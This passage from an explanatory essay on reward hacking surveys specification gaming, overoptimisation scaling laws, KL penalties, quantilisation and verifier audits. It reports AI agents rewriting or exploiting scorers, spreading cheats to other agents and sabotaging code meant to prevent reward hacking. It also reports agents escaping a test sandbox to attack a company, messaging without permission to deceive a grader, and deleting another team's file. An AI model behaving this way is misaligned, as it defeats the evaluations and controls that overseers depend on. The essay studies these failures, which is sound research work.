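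| Learned score | Maths answers | Average verdict of four AI judges | Presented wrong answers in a way the judges accepted | Most of the judges made the same mistakes | *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* |
| Hand-written score | CoastRunners boat | Points for hitting green blocks along the course | Circled and hit the same blocks repeatedly | The score paid for the same progress many times | Krakovna and colleagues |
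| Hand-written score | Lego stacking | Height of the red block's bottom face | Turned the block upside down | The score left out part of the task | Krakovna and colleagues |
| Test or grader | OpenAI's o3 on programming tasks | Undisclosed in training, none in the test | Used stored answers or altered the scoring code | The agent could reach the grader | METR |
| Test or grader | Teams with a faulty test | None, only a label of "accepted" or "rejected" | Wrote code to satisfy the faulty test | The test was wrong, and agents copied one another | Vaid |
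| Test or grader | 100 maths agents | Verdict of an automatic grader | Passed 34 problems without solving them | One agent found a flaw and the others adopted it | Import AI |

Wang and colleagues sort cases by what the agent exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, or the environment where scoring takes place. They put both camera tricks and rewritten tests in the last group. Sorting by what failed separates camera tricks from rewritten tests, which is useful because gaming and tampering need different remedies.

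### Learned scores that were wrong about unusual outputs

Christiano and colleagues wanted their simulated hand to grasp an object. They trained the reward model on feedback from people who watched the hand on video. From the camera's position, a hand hovering in front of the object looked like it was holding the object.

The reward model may have predicted people's ratings perfectly. Suppose that early in training, 90% of the clips that look like a grasp really show one. A reward of 0.9 for such a clip is then a correct expectation. But hovering is easier than grasping, so training makes it more common. If only 5% of the apparent grasps are real by the end, the correct expectation is 0.05, while the reward is still 0.9 because it was estimated from the earlier clips.

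Krakovna and colleagues note that more feedback can correct a reward model when an agent exploits its errors. That works if the evaluators can see the error. Here they would probably have approved of the hovering hand again, so a second camera would have helped more than additional clips.

A style that people associate with good answers is the language model's counterpart to a good camera angle. Wang and colleagues list excessive length, agreement with the user, neat formatting and "politeness inflation", in which answers become more deferential or apologetic without becoming more useful. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o is probably another case, although OpenAI never isolated the effect of user ratings.

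Using an AI judge in place of people replaces their blind spots with the judge's own. The clearest cases come from training experiments rather than products. One experiment produced the maths answers in the table. In another, a process reward model gave high scores to solutions consisting of "Thank you". In both, the researchers could compare the answers with known solutions, so they could be sure the scores were wrong. These experiments are therefore better evidence than most complaints about flattering chatbots, where someone first has to decide how good the answer was.

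A learned safeguard can fail in the same way. Agents that play the video game *Road Runner* tend to get themselves killed near the end of the first level, because they can then repeat it and collect more points. In 2017 William Saunders and colleagues trained a network on human examples to block the fatal moves. The network missed some of them in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent learned to get killed there. It was exploiting both a loophole in the game's score and an estimation error in the network meant to close it.

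### Hand-written scores with a loophole

In the racing game CoastRunners, the designers wanted the boat to finish quickly, but they also gave it points for hitting green blocks along the course to help it learn. Suppose finishing earns 100 points and one circle through a group of blocks earns 30. Four circles would then earn more than finishing, and the boat could keep circling. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's circling to a shaping reward that was not potential-based, which was also the problem with the circling bicycle.

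In the Lego case, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. If the blocks are equally tall, that face is at the same height whether the red block sits on the blue one or lies upside down on the table, so both outcomes earn the same reward. Flipping a block is much easier than stacking it. To rule out flipping, the reward would also have had to require that the red block be upright and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

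In these two cases, the proxy failed without any estimation error. The computer measured the height of the bottom face correctly, and the score involved no beliefs about what the designers wanted, so there was no posterior that could be wrong or average that could hide a disagreement. An ensemble or a penalty for uncertainty would have changed nothing, because every copy of the score would have given the upside-down block the same value. A designer could still treat the written score only as evidence of what people want, as inverse reward design does, but then the agent would be maximising something other than that score.

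So the boat is a poor example of what goes wrong when an agent maximises an expected value, although people often use it as one. It illustrates well how thoroughly an agent searches, because the agent tried circling, which the designers had not thought of.

In some cases the fault is in the simulator rather than in the score. A simulator bug let one simulated robot, which was meant to walk, hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues think such cases also matter outside simulators. For example, the designer of a traffic-routing system might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing computers have no security holes.

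They also point out that an unexpected solution isn't always a bad one. They place the flipped block on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's Move 37 and say that nobody has an objective way to separate the two. The boat did well if the experiment was only meant to test whether a learning algorithm can collect points.

### Agents that cheat on tests and graders

Programs interfered with their graders long before language models existed. Around 1983, Eurisko, a program that developed its own problem-solving rules, gave its top rating to a rule that did nothing except assign itself credit for what other rules had achieved. The programmers then moved part of the code to where the rules couldn't change it. GenProg, a program for repairing software, once passed a test by deleting the file that contained the correct output.

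METR found similar behaviour in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. On programming and AI research tasks, o3 sometimes returned an answer that the scorer had already calculated, or replaced the scorer with one that always reported success. Returning the scorer's answer is closer to reward gaming, while replacing the scorer is clearly reward tampering.

The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the tasks. METR detected it in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and about 30% on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, but those tasks may also have been harder.

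On many tasks o3 could tell that it was cheating. After it had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt described that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. Human testers earned money for high scores on METR's tasks, and METR knows of only one who did anything comparable. (They did have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.)

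The boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, so we can describe its failure as ignorance of what the designers wanted. That description doesn't fit o3, which could already give a fairly accurate account of what the user wanted but didn't act on it. A more accurate value model would help in such a case only if training rewarded the agent according to that model.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to make failing code look as if it had passed its tests. It also started to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded. For example, when it worked on a research project about reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code meant to prevent reward hacking. Ordinary safety training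 made the model behave well in chat, but the harmful behavior persisted when it worked as an agent.

The same researchers largely prevented this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, and the graders still rewarded it, but it no longer went on to sabotage. So even when we know exactly which reward a model received, we can't infer from the reward alone what the model learned.

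### How cheating spreads from one agent to another

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat the system had labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

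No agent received a reward in these experiments, and no training took place. Vaid suggests that agents may copy because the label acts as permission, or because the teammate's code shows them a method that works. There is evidence for both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label matters, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

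Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, versus 30% when they stayed silent. A warning helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat "accepted", but 20% did if the cheat had no label.

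None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all the tasks were of one type.

AI agents at Google DeepMind found a way to cheat that nobody had planted. According to Import AI, 100 agents were working together on 71 problems and had correctly solved 37 in 57 minutes when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and the group "solved" the other 34 problems in the next 27 minutes. Some agents avoided the exploit at first but adopted it under competitive pressure.

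Sharing makes rare errors in a grader much more dangerous. If each agent has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of 100 independent agents finds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a shared library, all of them can then use it. This resembles best-of-N, except that the group keeps what it finds and uses it on every later problem.

Something similar happened outside a controlled experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages without permission while they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

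### How often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It shows the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest, according to Faisal, was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can differ widely between models from the same company.

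The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is less certain. A model that cheated in only one of 125 runs (five runs of each of 25 scenarios) would have a rate of 0.8%. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan also uses a broad definition. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The deletion was unwanted, but the agent didn't fool a grader. The UK's AI Security Institute counts as cheating any prohibited or out-of-scope action that an agent takes to achieve its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that, by this definition, every model the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least occasionally. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview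 in 7.8%. These figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, so they don't show that OpenAI's models improved more than tenfold between July and November.

The measured rate of cheating also depends heavily on how carefully the runs are checked. Two earlier audits of cybersecurity tests had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 1,518 runs by 22 models individually and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs when the prompt didn't mention it. Part of the difference must come from the choice of models and tasks. But excluding the cheated runs lowered the models' average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%, so an audit that missed them would have overstated the models' skill.

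Kouremetis also found that strict instructions helped more than they had with o3. Detailed prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more under the strictest prompt, but each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so one or two extra cases could be luck.

Nobody knows how much cheating remains undetected. METR compared two ways of finding it in the same set of runs by an older Claude model, inspecting unusually high scores and having an AI monitor read the transcripts. Inspection found three cases and the monitor found four, including two that both found. If the two methods missed cases independently, a standard estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which would suggest that both missed one case. If the people and models doing the checking also shared errors, and so tended to miss the same cases, there were probably more.

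*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds detectable ways to cheat to a set of programming tasks, so that a program can recognise when an agent uses one. This gives reliable counts of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but does not measure how often they find others.

### From a case to its cause

People record cases of reward gaming because they are funny or alarming. They rarely record an agent gaining half a point by adding a needless sentence, although the earlier experiments with reward models suggest that such small distortions are very common. Collecting more cases doesn't correct this bias. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, and an AI classifier labelled 217 of them (6%) as reward hacking. The site describes its entries as reports,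 not verified events. There is also no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the 6% doesn't measure how often agents cheat.

A bigger problem in deciding whether expectations or beliefs are at fault is that recorded cases usually omit the reward, and companies rarely publish the rewards they train on. METR notes that o3 received no reward for scoring highly on METR's tests, and infers that it learned to cheat in training, in environments that resembled the tests. This is plausible, but o3 could have learned the same behaviour from a program with a bug in its checks, an AI judge that overrated confident reports of success, or a summed reward in which passing tests outweighed everything else. These would need quite different repairs.

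A test can also produce cheating that has little to do with any particular reward. In one of Vaid's comparisons, 4 of 68 agents (6%) cheated when they had an empty record to look at. Among agents that worked alone and read one extra sentence, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. All the agents were copies of the same trained model, so the rewards it received can't explain the difference.

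The more informative cases are those in which researchers knew the reward, had an independent way to check the results and changed one thing at a time. Some implicate the model's beliefs, and others the rule that turns those beliefs into reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* gave an AI judge the correct answers to a tenth of the problems and left the rule for turning verdicts into reward unchanged. Improving the judge's beliefs in this way was enough to stop the policy from getting worse. Cheng and colleagues kept their process reward model as it was but replaced the sum of its scores with the minimum, and their policy stopped writing plans that led nowhere. Since the model's beliefs had not changed, summing the scores had caused much of the problem.

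## How much optimisation can a learned value model bear before real performance falls?

Suppose Ana's robot cooks the dinner that its reward model scores highest, first out of 10 candidates, then out of 100, then out of 10,000. If the model's errors were normally distributed, independent of true value and of the same typical size for every dinner, the dinners would keep getting better, though more slowly than their scores. With real reward models, the dinners often get better at first and then worse, a decline researchers call *overoptimisation*. Finding the turning point requires knowing the true value of the chosen dinners, and Ana can't taste thousands of them.

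### Using a larger model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the gold score of the result.

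They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N, they calculated this as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for 10 candidates and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends downwards later. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain is 0.90 for 10 candidates and 1.18 for 100. It peaks at 1.25 for about 1,400 candidates and falls to 1.16 for 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

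The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could bear more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain it. For example, a reward model may be trained only on cases in which longer answers were better, and so keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Its estimates would then be reasonable for the original policy's answers but wrong for the optimised policy's.

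An experiment scored by a gold model can't detect that model's mistakes, including those it learned from human judgements. If people mistake a robot hand hovering near an object for one grasping it, a gold model trained on their ratings will probably do the same, and the experiment will count the hovering as a success. Gao and colleagues call this gap between the labels and what people intend the main limitation of their work. Real performance may therefore start to fall earlier than the measurements show.

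### What happens when the agent becomes more capable

Greater capability can also make an agent optimise harder. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards by hand for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, managing blood glucose and playing the video game *Riverraid*. They varied the size of the agent's network and, in some tasks, its training time, the precision of its actions or the quality of its observations. In five of the nine cases, greater capability led to a lower true reward, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly.

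In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The average speed rose because nobody on the motorway had to brake, but the stopped car never reached its destination. Designers who tested only the small networks would have had little warning of this.

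Greater capability didn't always do harm. In *Riverraid*, larger networks usually flew better, and both the proxy and the true reward increased. Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. They compared only two sizes, though. Both models could probably already produce the kinds of answers their reward model overrated, whereas the small traffic networks apparently never found the slip-road trick.

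### How much the data can support

Some later methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods' performance follows the same curve as reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the problem. The exact formula is uncertain, because a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

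Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The designer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K. If a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

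σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K follows from a general inequality. For any positive t, a policy within the budget can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2M.

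If every answer is relevant (p = 1), the limit from the data is 3.77σ with 600 comparisons and 5.16σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in proportion to the logarithm of pM. A smaller budget misses some of the available improvement, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

A policy can come close to the limit, for example when the proxy equals the posterior mean of the true reward. Optimising such a proxy harder does not lower the true reward on average, so if the true reward does fall, the reward model's scores are not correct posterior means for the answers the policy now produces.

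Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each could achieve. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The researchers selected and reweighted answers from a fixed language model, so they haven't yet tested the rule by training a policy.

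### A more accurate judge can be a worse reward

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. AI judges provided the rewards by comparing pairs of stories, and a judge with 32 billion parameters served as the gold standard. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight settings. After the peak, those policies lost 60 Elo points on average, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges.

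The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. But the same pattern appeared among the reasoning judges, where one that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. Accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how much optimisation a judge can bear, as Shang and colleagues also found.

Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even beyond the size of the policy. With a policy of 4 billion parameters, the best immediate judge was the largest one tested, with 14 billion. The largest reasoning judge, however, was slightly worse than the one with 8 billion. Larger judges also need more computing power for every pair of stories.

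The study also shows the limits of a gold model. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of held-out story pairs. But when one policy reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold judge also answered immediately, so it may have shared some preferences with the smaller immediate judges. Another AI judge preferred the policy trained with an immediate judge in only 42 of 80 story pairs.

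### Finding the hacking threshold

If the designer can score a sample of outputs by both the proxy and the true reward, she can estimate in advance the strength of optimisation beyond which the true reward falls. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the *hacking threshold*. Past it, the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. Their methods select among finished outputs without training the policy. In best-of-N, the strength of optimisation is N, the number of outputs sampled.

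The method first replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the original policy's outputs, so that u runs from 0 to 1. Best-of-N then selects an output at percentile u with probability density N × u^(N−1). If r(u) is the average true reward at that percentile, the winner's average true reward is

∫ r(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

Suppose r(u) = u − u^100. True value then rises almost one-for-one with the percentile up to about the 95th, and falls to zero at the 100th. The winner's average true value is N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 100).

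| Candidates (N) | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

The hacking threshold is exactly 10. With 100 candidates, the robot does no better than if it cooked the first dinner it thought of.

The main theorem by Khalaf and colleagues describes the shape of this curve for selection methods that meet two conditions. First, for any two strengths, the ratio of the stronger setting's density to the weaker one's must increase with u. Second, the derivative of the log density with respect to strength must be continuous and increasing in u. Best-of-N meets both conditions. Under the theorem, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as strength increases or changes direction exactly once. Optimisation would then help throughout, hurt throughout, help and then hurt, or hurt and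 then help.

The claim is too general. Suppose dinners between the 50th and 90th percentiles are worth 1, dinners in the top 0.1% are also worth 1, and all others are worth 0. Best-of-N then averages 0.40 with one candidate, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 50 and 0.63 with 1,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The conclusion holds for best-of-N if r(u) changes direction at most once, as in the previous example, but a designer can't assume that it does.

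Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the strength at which a small increase no longer changes the true reward. For best-of-N, it solves

∫ r(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

If the curve can turn more than once, the solution might be the wrong turning point. Calculating the whole curve is safer and requires no additional data. Getting enough true scores is harder, because the result for N = 1,000 depends mostly on the top 0.1% of outputs, and a small random sample will probably contain none of them.

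HedgeTune can also tune a softer form of best-of-N, which selects each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × its proxy score). In one test, the researchers reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. The tuned soft version achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N when there were about 50 or more candidates. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends the idea to several reward models, using a few true scores to choose each model's weight. A weight can be negative, which helps if a reward model tends to give worse answers higher scores.

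### The KL penalty and early stopping

As in Gans's example, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results. If one answer was originally a million times rarer than another, its reward must be higher by λ × log(1,000,000), about 13.8λ, for the two to become equally probable. An answer that the reference policy never gives still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

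Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made training settle sooner, so it worked like early stopping, which ends training before the decline. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues, for instance, found a small penalty useful when combined with a pessimistic ensemble.

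Early stopping takes almost no computing power, but the designer needs a measure other than the proxy to know when to stop. Raychev and colleagues trained one policy whose gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and had dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold judge would prefer the earlier version about 85% of the time. The right time to stop also varies between policies. With the same type of reasoning judge, a policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320 and one with 8 billion at around step 130.

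Too much caution also lowers real performance. When Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the pull towards the reference policy, the peak gold rating was 1,122 at the weakest of five settings and 357 at the strongest. Designers can easily lose more performance by stopping optimisation at the wrong point than they would have lost to reward hacking.

### Why heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty

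KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change overall, so a policy can make an extremely rare output far more common while increasing KL divergence only slightly. How much reward it gains by doing so depends on how extreme the reward model's largest errors are.

Suppose the chance that a dinner's score is too high by more than x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. This is a *heavy-tailed* distribution, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. One dinner in 10¹² is then overrated by more than a million points. A robot that cooks one of these dinners once in every thousand evenings, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 1,000 points per evening on average. The KL divergence is only

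0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.02

The robot gains this reward without improving Ana's dinners, and the penalty would have to subtract about 50,000 points per unit of KL divergence to cancel the gain. The robot could get still more reward for the same penalty by choosing even rarer dinners.

If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, one dinner in 10¹² is overrated by more than about 7 points. Cooking such a dinner one evening in a thousand would gain only about 0.007 points per evening, so even a mild penalty would prevent it.

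In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while doing no better than the original model. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true value. But in Gans's example, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the errors have no tail, and a weak penalty still leads to the worst answer. The favourable result must therefore also depend on whether the errors are related to true value.

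When Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in real reward models, the results were consistent with light tails. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the declines measured so far. Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may be different, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the world. A reward based on sales or on the number of people who watch a video could well have heavy tails. Capping the reward would prevent this problem, but not the one in Gans's example.

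### Quantilisation

A *quantiliser* limits how much more common any single output can become than it would be under a policy the designer trusts, such as cooking from Ana's cookbook. It ranks the trusted policy's possible outputs by the proxy, then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each output by how often the trusted policy would choose it. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2016, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Taylor's paper among attempts to reduce the risk from a faulty objective by limiting optimisation.

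The safety guarantee holds because outputs in the top fraction q become 1/q times as probable as under the trusted policy, and all others get a probability of zero. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted policy's, whatever the proxy's errors, as long as harm is never negative.

Suppose one cookbook dinner in 10,000 makes someone ill, which lowers its true value by 100 points. The expected harm is then 0.01 points per dinner. Otherwise, true value and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with variance 1, as in the earlier example of the 100 dinners.

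| Fraction q | Average true value before illness | Greatest possible expected harm | Balance in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cookbook) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.1 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 2.38 | 10 | −7.62 |

In the worst case, the reward model ranks every harmful dinner at the top. Of these options, q = 0.1 offers the best guarantee. At q = 0.0001, every dinner the robot cooks could be harmful.

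In the heavy-tailed example, the robot made a group of dinners a billion times more common with a KL divergence of only 0.02. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could make them at most ten times more common, although its KL divergence is higher, at log 10 ≈ 2.3. A policy with a small KL divergence can therefore still make rare disasters much more common.

The drawback is that a quantiliser rarely finds anything its trusted policy wouldn't have found. It is also only as safe as that policy. If the robot quantilises each of five steps separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become 10⁵ times as likely, so the designer should apply the limit to whole plans. This is hard with a language model, because very few of its random attempts at a long task may succeed.

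### Retraining the reward model on new outputs

Another option is to improve the feedback so that the decline comes later. If a reward model fails on outputs unlike its training data, designers can collect comparisons of the new outputs and retrain it. Gao and colleagues calculate what k rounds of this would achieve if each round covered an equal share of the distance d:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

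For a total distance d, retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and gaining that much again takes four rounds in total. The survey by Wang and colleagues also reports that the gains shrink with each round. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues don't expect to hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

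Retraining doesn't change α, so the losses from ordinary random noise remain. It also can't correct mistakes that people repeat when they judge the new outputs. Each round requires new human judgements and computing power, and repeated learning can give the agent a chance to influence its own reward.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by updating only a small part of the reward model at each step. They also give it the policy's internal activations, which change as the policy learns. With this method, a Llama model of 8 billion parameters beat a standard reference on 34.5% of answers, adjusted for length, compared with 28.4% with a fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

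The method needs no new human labels. For each prompt, it takes the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest, and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scored one. The gain in accuracy suggests that the policy's activations help to predict GPT-4's judgements. But if the top answer is overrated, the update could reinforce the bias that caused the overrating.

### Rewards from tests and exact answers

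For some tasks, designers can replace the learned score with a *verifier*, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. If the verifier were always right, its score would match correctness, and no amount of optimisation against it could do harm. But someone has to write the solutions or tests first, and few tasks have them. For example, a thermometer can check whether Ana's chicken is hot enough, but not whether it tastes good.

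Verifiers also make mistakes. Code can pass every available test and fail on other inputs, and a robot could heat only the part of the chicken where Ana puts the thermometer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens when a verifier accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Suppose such a verifier initially accepts 50% of a model's answers, and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 90% but three fifths of the accepted answers are now wrong, the reward nearly doubles while the share of correct answers falls to 36%.

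Two effects determine whether the share of wrong accepted answers grows. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is that training reinforces these answers in proportion to how common they already are, so they can spread faster as they become more common. The second, leakage, depends on what correct, wrong and rejected answers have in common. If the features that distinguish correct answers from rejected ones are even more typical of wrong accepted answers, training the model to answer correctly also teaches it to cheat. Leakage can also have the opposite effect and limit cheating.

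The training record can't show which of these is happening. It contains the prompts, the answers and the verifier's verdicts, and it would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or many were wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor relying only on this record can tell the two cases apart, and that no correction based on it can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. The same is true of a KL penalty, which uses only the policy and the verifier. The proofs don't apply to a person who knows enough mathematics to check a solution, because that knowledge comes from outside the record.

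### What audits can add

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, in which someone checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method applies a correction that makes the wrong answers found in audits less likely, and removes any part of that correction that would change how quickly the verifier's acceptance rate rises. If the audits represent the wrong answers well enough and the correction is strong enough, correct answers replace wrong ones.

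One experiment tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct.

| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2% |
| Verifier, with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |
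| Verifier, with all accepted answers audited | 97.2% |

With the verifier alone, 99.4% of the answers passed. The audits worked extremely well, but the task was easy to audit. Copying the hint was the main way to cheat, so a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to show what nearly all the cheating looked like. The researchers had also taught the model to cheat before this training began, so examples were plentiful from the start.

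Rarer errors take many more audits to find. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random audit of 60 answers has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% are wrong, the same chance requires auditing about 3,000. A designer who can audit only 60 may not discover the exploit until training has made it common. Even an audit of every accepted answer misses errors that the auditors can't spot.

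## Can the learning of values be protected from the agent that is paid by it?

Audits help only if the agent can't influence the auditor. If Ana's robot can choose which evening she tastes its cooking, it can wait until she is too tired to notice the rice. Researchers have proposed several designs that remove the incentive to do this. All of them assume, as any design must, that some of the evidence about values is beyond the agent's influence.

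### Why no agent can manage without assumptions

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies decision problems in which the reward an agent observes may differ from the true reward, depending on the agent's state. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

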